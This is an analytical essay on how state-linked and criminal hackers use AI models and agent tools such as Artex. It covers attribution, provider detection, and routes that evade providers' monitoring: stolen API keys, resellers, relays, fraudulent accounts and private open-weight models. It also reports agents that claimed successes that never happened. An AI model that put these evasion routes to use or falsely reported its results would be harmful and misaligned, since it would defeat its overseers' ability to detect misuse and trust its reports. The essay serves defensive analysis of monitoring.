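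Several organisations have linked Artex to hackers who are or may be Chinese. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's findings. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* summarises Amazon's. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) mentions another CrowdStrike claim. The last row of the table comes from December press reports.

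| Targets | Who made the claim | Suspected operators |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | CrowdStrike | A Chinese speaker after money (moderate confidence) |
| Customers of the software company ConnectWise | Microsoft | Storm-0940, "China-state-aligned" |
| Web applications that held AI access keys | Amazon | Several "Chinese-nexus" groups (moderate confidence) |
| About 140 targets in 11 days | CrowdStrike | Vapor Panda, described as Chinese |
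| US government agencies | Unnamed US officials, in The New York Times | Hackers tied to China |

Microsoft's claim is the best evidence that state-linked hackers have used Artex. ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' computers, so an attacker who gets into its systems may be able to reach its customers. It took some of its cloud services offline after the attack. In the first version of its alert, the FBI said the attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer organisations. The text published six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins". The 2,250 figure therefore measures how many organisations the attackers tried to get into, and they may have broken into far fewer.

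In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz report that Storm-0940 also tried to use Artex to reach other parts of the software industry. Two security teams have now described the group's use of the tool, but Microsoft still tracks the group under a provisional Storm number.

Amazon's evidence for a state link is weaker. The company runs a network of decoy systems, and Artex agents sent requests to decoys that looked like services for accessing language models. The requests contained the agents' working notes, which showed Amazon how the campaigns operated. Amazon based its attribution on prompts in simplified Chinese, Chinese time-zone settings, the choice of tools, and targets that suited Chinese interests. Such clues can place an operator in China without showing who employs them. Most of the activity looks like crime. The operators told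 the agents to leave out government domains, which would be odd for a spy agency, and another campaign tried to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

The notes may also overstate what the agents did. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says Amazon could not verify the results the agents claimed on systems it could not see. The security firm Check Point found that Artex agents still fail and report successes that never happened, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The claim about Vapor Panda is the hardest to assess, because The Vanguard USA gives it one sentence and doesn't explain what CrowdStrike counted as a breach.

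### Had any AI provider noticed?

By early December 2026 no AI provider was publicly known to have found a state-linked Artex user in its own logs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell access to language models, but they seem to have learned about Artex mainly from their security businesses. Amazon used its decoys, while Google's November report drew on its tracking of hackers, the defences on its own platforms and break-ins that its Mandiant unit had investigated.

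Claude is the clearest example of a hosted model used in these campaigns. CrowdStrike found that the South Korean attackers used it alongside Artex from late September to early October. Anthropic may have noticed them too, but its September report was published too early to include them.

Researchers have learned a lot from servers that attackers left open to the internet. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an exposed Artex control panel. About 650 were in two blocks of identically configured machines, so a few operators may have controlled a large share of the total. Some panels may belong to legitimate security testers. McCarthy and Ramati followed one attack from both sides because the operator's logs had leaked. Scans miss operators who put their control panels behind a firewall, so this evidence has its own selection effect.

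Artex is fairly easy for victims to recognise because it gives up stealth for speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google has added rules to its security products to detect Artex. But an alert helps only if somebody acts on it before the attackers finish, which is difficult when an intrusion takes less than three hours. Google also expects such tools to become stealthier.

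### The breaches at US agencies

On 4 December 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The report cited US officials, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) declined to comment to Reuters. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes hacking and objected to "disinformation" that uses cybersecurity to smear the country.

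If the officials are right, this is the most serious use of AI by state-linked hackers described so far, but much of it is still unconfirmed. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* says it was unclear how extensive the breaches were, or whether they differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier campaigns. Officials and specialists told the newspaper that so many intrusions at once were unusual. President Trump played the matter down, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us", which acknowledges Chinese spying in general but doesn't confirm these breaches.

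The use of Artex is poor evidence of who was responsible, because anyone can download it and financially motivated hackers have done so. The targets are better evidence, because criminals have little reason to seek out CIA and FBI networks. However, a program that tries known flaws on many organisations at once could reach a government system that its operator had not planned to attack. In the same week, CISA warned that hackers were using Artex and similar tools more often.

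Neither press account names the language model used in the attacks. Reuters asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate answer, but this isn't evidence that the hackers used a GPT model, because the same story also covered a separate report on the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the hackers used an American model, its provider may have missed them, but if they ran DeepSeek privately, no provider could have detected them.

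### Models on private computers

AI companies know about state use of private models mostly from operators who also used a hosted one. The private models behind the Chinese targeting software, the "cyber special operations" and the Malian surveillance platform became known only because someone had also used Claude or ChatGPT for part of the work.

These cases show that state-linked operators do use private models, but not how many do. An official who used only a private model would leave no record at any AI company. Outsiders might find traces of a language model in malware, as Google's analysts did with the Russian-linked decoy code, but such traces seldom show where the model was running.

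Besides offering secrecy, open-weight models suit hackers because they are free and users can modify them to remove restrictions on malicious requests, as Mint notes. Anthropic's Logan Graham thought the Chinese group in the 2025 espionage campaign chose Claude for its ability to write code and work as an agent. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek suggests that a year later, cheaper models were good enough for many break-ins, especially when the tool relies on flaws that victims have not patched.

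An attacker who stole a hosted model's files could also run the model without the company seeing how it was used. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the assessments came from the RAND Corporation, which had no access to its systems. According to Reuters' summary, the report described a vulnerability but did not allege a theft.

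### Stolen access keys

A company that builds a language model into its software identifies itself to the provider with a key, a long string of characters. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model in the company's name and at its expense.

Underground shops resell stolen access to AI models, and the trade is large. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million in the worst ones before anyone stopped the abuse. In another case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours before the credentials stopped working. The operators in Amazon's case kept their stolen keys in a shared pool and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

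Abuse on this scale is likely to show up on the victim's bill. A spy who wanted a few dozen translations or phishing emails a day would add little to a large company's bill, so the victim would be less likely to notice.

There is little evidence that governments use stolen keys. The nearest example is the groups Amazon called "Chinese-nexus", which were probably criminals. The absence of better cases is hard to interpret, because a provider that caught a state operator with a stolen key might cancel the key without learning who had taken it.

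### Unofficial resellers

Resellers buy or create accounts with an AI company and sell access to people who can't or don't want to open their own. Many customers may share one account, as with the pooled accounts of the Chinese group UNC5673, so the provider sees a mixture of unrelated work.

The best-documented customers with state ties are scientists. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists associated with civilian or military institutions. It was based in a region that Anthropic does not serve, and it reached Claude partly through a service that does not retain the content of requests. Many businesses want this for confidentiality, but it leaves investigators with much less to review.

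When Anthropic banned the accounts, it also worked with partners to take down the relays that carried the traffic. Although Anthropic knew who the operator was and what to look for, the platform's researchers could still reach Claude afterwards through partners that retain no content. Claude later helped edit papers from the chikungunya work, which suggests that the research had moved beyond a funding proposal.

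A reseller's customer may also finish before anyone investigates. The relay that served more than a dozen customers through one account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used the relay for about an hour to write a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. Claude's classifiers didn't block the request, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic does not accuse these scientists of intending harm, but their cases show that people in state institutions can get American models through a middleman.

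### How long can evasion last?

The largest known efforts to evade an AI company's controls had a commercial purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it tied to three Chinese AI companies. It accused them of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Its September report added operators linked to Alibaba. These companies are not intelligence services, but they have money, skilled engineers and a strong reason to keep their access, so their experience gives some idea of what a well-funded state operator could do.

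The number of accounts shows that a determined organisation can get past the checks on new customers thousands of times, but it gives little indication of how long any one account survived. Evaders have also reached Anthropic's best models. The only misuse case in the September report that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models was distillation.

Distillation is also harder to hide than most state work, because it needs a very large number of answers. Anthropic found the accounts and connected them to particular companies despite the companies' efforts to hide. An intelligence analyst who wants a weekly briefing needs only one account and a few requests. The comparison with distillation therefore probably understates how long a patient state operator could go undetected, though it may overstate how hard such an operator would try to return after a ban.

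Other cases give better information about time, although not all of them involve a government.

| Users | Route | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for extortion | One stolen key | About three weeks |
| The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties | Stolen keys | A month |
| Artex operators recorded by Amazon's decoys | A pool of stolen keys | 3 October to 5 November 2026 |
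| A bird-flu researcher outside the United States | Disguised location | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
| Life-science researchers, some with military ties | Reseller platform | Access restored within days of the bans, and still in use weeks later |

The bird-flu researcher went undetected for weeks but used Anthropic's older, weaker models, because its classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the older models provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. A provider can therefore limit how much its models help a user it hasn't detected.

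Most of the times in the table are a few weeks, long enough for serious damage. The ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key to compromise a French retail chain and to continue attacking a nonprofit organisation. The table includes only evaders who were eventually found, so it can't show how long the most successful ones last.

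## Does the record show that skilled attackers get caught, or only careless ones?

AI companies have caught people working for some of the world's most experienced hacking services, but that doesn't show that skilled attackers usually get caught. Anthropic comes closest to that view, since it described the 2025 Claude Code campaign, which it detected, as "highly sophisticated". The law firm Mishcon de Reya and Tiffany Saade, a Cisco researcher interviewed by CyberScoop, think the most capable attackers probably avoid the models that companies monitor. A more cautious view, which Anthropic's own caveats support, is that nobody can tell from the published cases.

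An attacker can be both skilled and careless. GTG-20006, the Russian-speaking espionage operation, hid well from its victims but not from Anthropic. The case suggests that technical skill alone doesn't keep a group from being detected by a provider. It isn't evidence of how often providers detect operators who are skilled and also careful about what a provider can see.

### Well-known groups

The best evidence that skilled groups get caught is that the list includes several that outsiders already considered skilled before ChatGPT existed. One is Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group that OpenAI banned in February 2024. Specialists consistently rank it among the most dangerous hacking groups, according to Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay in *A tale of two cybers*, a study of how security companies report on hackers. Google has since caught APT31 and APT42 using Gemini.

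A provider can also detect an attack while it is still being planned. Anthropic found some of GTG-20006's targets in the group's plans and reconnaissance, so it could in principle warn an organisation before the group broke in. This works best with groups that give the model a lot of work, because a spy who only has a letter translated reveals little about what comes next.

A large hacking service employs many people, and the ones an AI company catches may not be its best. With Microsoft's help, OpenAI caught and banned Forest Blizzard users who had asked about satellite protocols and simple scripts. They belonged to a skilled service, but the ban doesn't show that they were among its most skilled hackers.

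The more serious cases have a different weakness, which is uncertainty about who the attackers were. GTG-20006 used Claude to carry out real intrusions, but its link to Midnight Blizzard is tentative. Anthropic was confident that a state sponsored the Claude Code campaign, but it didn't match the attackers to a named group, so outsiders can't judge their skill from earlier work.

### Attackers who stay away

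Saade and Mishcon de Reya don't claim that only careless attackers get caught, but that the most capable ones have reason to stay away.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of evidence about AI-enabled hacking, argues that attackers are likely to leave hosted models if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on hosted models get too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. An attacker with a weaker model can make up some of the difference by running it for longer or building specialised software around it.

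There is some evidence for each condition. Artex users mostly chose cheap Chinese models. Mishcon de Reya's testing found that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model interfered with routine work by legitimate security professionals. Infosecurity Magazine reports that several Chinese security firms, including 360 Security Technology, claim their models match the specialised American ones at finding software flaws. Even if they are overstating this, a somewhat weaker model might be enough for many intrusions.

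Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that China's open-weight models are "running well beyond anyone's oversight". He also pointed to a decade of Chinese investment in training hackers. China therefore has the hackers and the models to operate without American companies seeing it.

Some Chinese hackers still seem to prefer Claude. In October 2026 the security company TrendAI described a suspected Chinese group that used Claude Code inside a victim's network to steal credentials and move between machines. TrendAI had low confidence that this was Earth Lamia, a known group. The hackers reached Claude through relay services, apparently to hide. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the case doesn't say whether Anthropic had noticed them.

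Readers can also easily overestimate how careless the caught operators were, because a company's investigators search the logs of suspected accounts for mistakes, but nobody does the same for operators who escaped notice. Other operators may have pasted documents as revealing as Sneer Review's performance review into ChatGPT without consequences. To test whether carelessness leads to detection, researchers would have to define carelessness before they knew who had been caught.

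### Two explanations for the same list

The published list would look the same whether companies caught most careful operators or very few of them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two situations.

| | Few careful operators | Many careful operators |
|---|---|---|
| Careful operators using hosted models | 5 | 60 |
| Share of careful operators caught | 60% | 5% |
| Careful operators on the list | 3 | 3 |
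| Careless operators using hosted models | 30 | 30 |
| Share of careless operators caught | 90% | 90% |
| Careless operators on the list | 27 | 27 |
| Operators missed | 5 | 60 |

Both situations produce a list of 30 caught operators, three of them careful. In the first, the companies caught 30 of 35 operators, or 86 per cent. In the second, they caught 30 of 90, or a third, and nearly all the operators they missed were careful.

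The list isn't completely uninformative. If the companies catch or miss each careful operator independently, the chance that they catch exactly three is:

Few careful operators: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.35

Many careful operators: 34,220 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁵⁷ ≈ 0.23

The first number in each line is the number of ways to choose three operators from 5 or from 60. Someone who thought the two situations equally likely before seeing the list should now favour the first by about 60 to 40, a small shift. A longer list wouldn't settle the question, because 30 careful operators on it could be 60 per cent of 50 careful operators in total or 5 per cent of 600.

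A better test would start with operators that somebody found without the provider's help. For example, a security firm that discovered ten careful operators in its customers' networks could ask the provider how many of them it had already banned. The answer should be about six in the first situation and probably none or one in the second. This test would still be biased if the operators that victims notice more easily are also easier for providers to detect.

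No published case tests this. Anthropic hasn't said whether it found GTG-20006 before Microsoft reported on the hotel method, and no provider has said that it had already noticed the state-linked Artex users.

Anthropic recognised part of this problem in its 2025 report. "We only have visibility into Claude usage," it wrote, but added that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". Google later found that Chinese groups had also tried to build automated hacking systems with Gemini, which gives this some support. But similar behaviour on two companies' models doesn't show that either company catches most of it.

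Sometimes investigators can't tell which company, if any, had a chance to catch an operation. Colin Ferris, who leads threat hunting at the security firm Silverfort, described an attack on organisations in Taiwan that used several AI agents at once to research targets and divide up the work. When one line of attack failed, another agent could look for a new one. The researchers who studied the attack couldn't identify the model. Ferris told Infosecurity Magazine that analysts should therefore distinguish what they observed in one operation from assumptions about the Chinese state's wider abilities.

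### Espionage before AI

Spies hid in computer networks for long periods before language models were available. In the SolarWinds case, customers began installing the tampered software update in spring 2020, and the security firm FireEye, itself a victim, discovered it that December. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. Investigators found both groups, but only after months or years.

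Security companies measure this delay as "dwell time", the number of days between an intruder's arrival and discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days across all intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that keeps access to a network open, stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases.

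These figures also include only the intrusions that somebody found. Mandiant (2026) says the overall median rose largely because of the number of long-running espionage and North Korean cases it handled. Undiscovered intrusions have no dwell time yet and can't raise the median, so the typical spy probably lasts longer than 122 days.

The 122 days and the roughly two weeks Anthropic took to detect the Claude Code campaign measure different things, so they don't show that providers find spies almost nine times as fast as victims do. Mandiant counts the time intruders spend in a victim's network, while Anthropic counted from the first hostile activity it could confirm on its own service. The group may also have kept some of its access to victims after the bans. Salmon Typhoon's year on OpenAI's models is closer to the older pattern.

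The record of espionage before AI suggests that skilled groups do get caught, but often late. This matters to a model provider because a group caught late may already have used the model for what it wanted.

### What companies choose to publish

A company that discovers an attack may not report it publicly. Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Of these, 629 came from security companies and 71 from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.

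One argument is that a company's public reports are mainly advertising. A company can't easily prove that its product works, but it can attract customers by exposing a difficult attack on an important victim. Companies would therefore prefer to report cases with unusual techniques, prominent victims and well-known attackers.

Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13 per cent) discussed threats to civil society, which includes activists and journalists, and only 22 made such threats their main subject. When companies named a country behind these attacks, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres also found operations by Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others.

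In one case, Citizen Lab described hackers with basic technical skills who were spying on Tibetan activists, on a budget it estimated at about $1,000. No security company had reported on them at the time. Recorded Future did six months later, after the hackers had become more sophisticated.

Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their counts can't prove that commercial motives caused the pattern. Independent centres are also biased, because they concentrate on civil society. But if AI companies choose cases in a similar way, skilled groups will make up a larger share of the published cases than of all the operators the companies ban. Anthropic's practice of publishing its most notable cases would have this effect.

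Careful operators are less likely to be detected, which makes the published operators look more careless than state users in general. But clumsy or routine operators are less likely to be written about, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so the proportion of skilled groups on the list is weak evidence for either answer.

The comparison with security companies isn't exact. AI companies see the attackers rather than the victims, so they can notice an attack on an exile who could never afford a security firm. Their reports cover the surveillance of dissidents at length. AI companies also have different interests, because a dramatic case can show that a company's monitoring works and that its model is powerful.

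### Where hosted models differ

An intruder in a victim's network can choose where to hide, and Kutscher explains that espionage groups use routers and remote-access devices that security software usually doesn't cover. These devices store little data, so investigators find few traces. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so if an intruder has been there for nearly 400 days, the records of how they got in were deleted long before anyone started looking.

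A user of a hosted model has much less control over the evidence because the provider holds the logs. The user can't delete them, and the provider can apply new detection methods to old activity. This gives providers an advantage over the victims of traditional espionage, and it helps explain how Anthropic could describe GTG-20006 in such detail.

The advantage depends on what the provider keeps. According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for requests to its Fable model so that it can look for misuse. That period is a third of the 90 days that Kutscher considers too short for victims. It is enough to investigate something that a classifier flags immediately, but it might not be enough to reconstruct a campaign that nobody suspected for six months. Some customers reach models through services that keep no content.

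Another difference is that skilled operators can avoid an AI company more easily than they can avoid their victims. A spy who wants a ministry's secrets usually has to break into the network of the ministry or of someone connected with it. Attackers don't have to use any particular company's AI model, and they can split the work between providers.

None of the state-linked operations counted earlier involved Volt Typhoon. The group may not use hosted models, or it may use them without anyone noticing. A provider may also have banned its accounts without identifying the group or publishing the case.

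### Does skill still identify a state?

The best support for Anthropic's view that an operation's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it comes from attackers with no apparent link to a government. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The attack created an administrator account without a password and worked on at least four sites. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

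A study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues supports Anthropic's claim with a larger sample. The typical account used Claude for 16 hacking techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The number of techniques is therefore a poor guide to a user's skill.

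Guru and colleagues also compared users' technical skill with the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The six riskiest users stayed in the same order when skill was removed from the score.

The way Anthropic caught these users may have weakened the correlation. Anthropic is more likely to ban skilled users who do something conspicuous and unskilled users who ask for something obviously dangerous. It may never ban a skilled attacker who asks for little and hides well, or an unskilled user who does nothing alarming. Skill could therefore matter more among all hostile users than among those Anthropic caught.

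Even so, the claim is convincing for the published cases, and it makes some of them weaker evidence that skilled attackers get caught, because a campaign that looks sophisticated may be the work of mediocre hackers with a capable model. What a group did before it had AI is a safer guide to its skill, so older groups such as Forest Blizzard are better evidence.

Guru and colleagues found that the riskiest users are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". Anthropic is developing ways to detect users who have AI agents carry out a whole operation. These methods should help catch skilled groups that automate their attacks, but they wouldn't catch a skilled hacker who uses Claude for occasional advice.

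### What a ban costs

Skilled groups might also make little effort to avoid detection because losing an account is a minor setback for them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the operators it banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. For such a group, a ban means slower translation and coding until it finds another model. OpenAI's cases include operators who returned after a ban and others who used several companies' models.

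New accounts seem easy to get in large numbers. Operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to Anthropic findings reported by CyberScoop. At its peak, the campaign exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude, or roughly 860 per account. An intelligence service would need far fewer accounts.

How much access a banned group keeps depends heavily on how quickly the provider recognises it when it returns. Suppose the group needs three days to return after each ban. If the provider takes 14 days to find it each time, the group has access for 14 days out of every 17, or 82 per cent of the time. If the provider finds it two days after each return, that falls to two days out of every five, or 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the scientists' reseller platform did restore its access to Claude within days of a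 ban.

A group that is caught can lose more than its account. The provider may learn the group's targets, warn the victims and publish details of its tools, as Anthropic did with GTG-20006. The group can have AI rebuild its malware, but it can't easily recover access that a victim has closed. A ban also does more damage if the group depends on one model at every stage of its work, as GTG-20006 did. The A2Z propaganda network went silent for a long time after its ban, which suggests that a ban can hurt even a simpler operation.

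Access to the best models may be harder to replace. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, apparently by repeating a method that had worked on one of them. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen methods of getting it failed. The effort suggests that such access was valuable, though one criminal's failure doesn't show that a state would fail.

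Whether a group accepts the risk of a ban probably depends on what it wants. A group that attacks many targets quickly, as in the Claude Code campaign, can gain a lot before it loses its accounts. Some Chinese operations have longer-term aims. According to Infosecurity Magazine, many experts believe China is placing hackers inside critical systems so that it can disrupt them if a war begins. That access is useful only if nobody finds it beforehand, so these hackers have more reason than most to run their models privately, even if a new account would cost them almost nothing.
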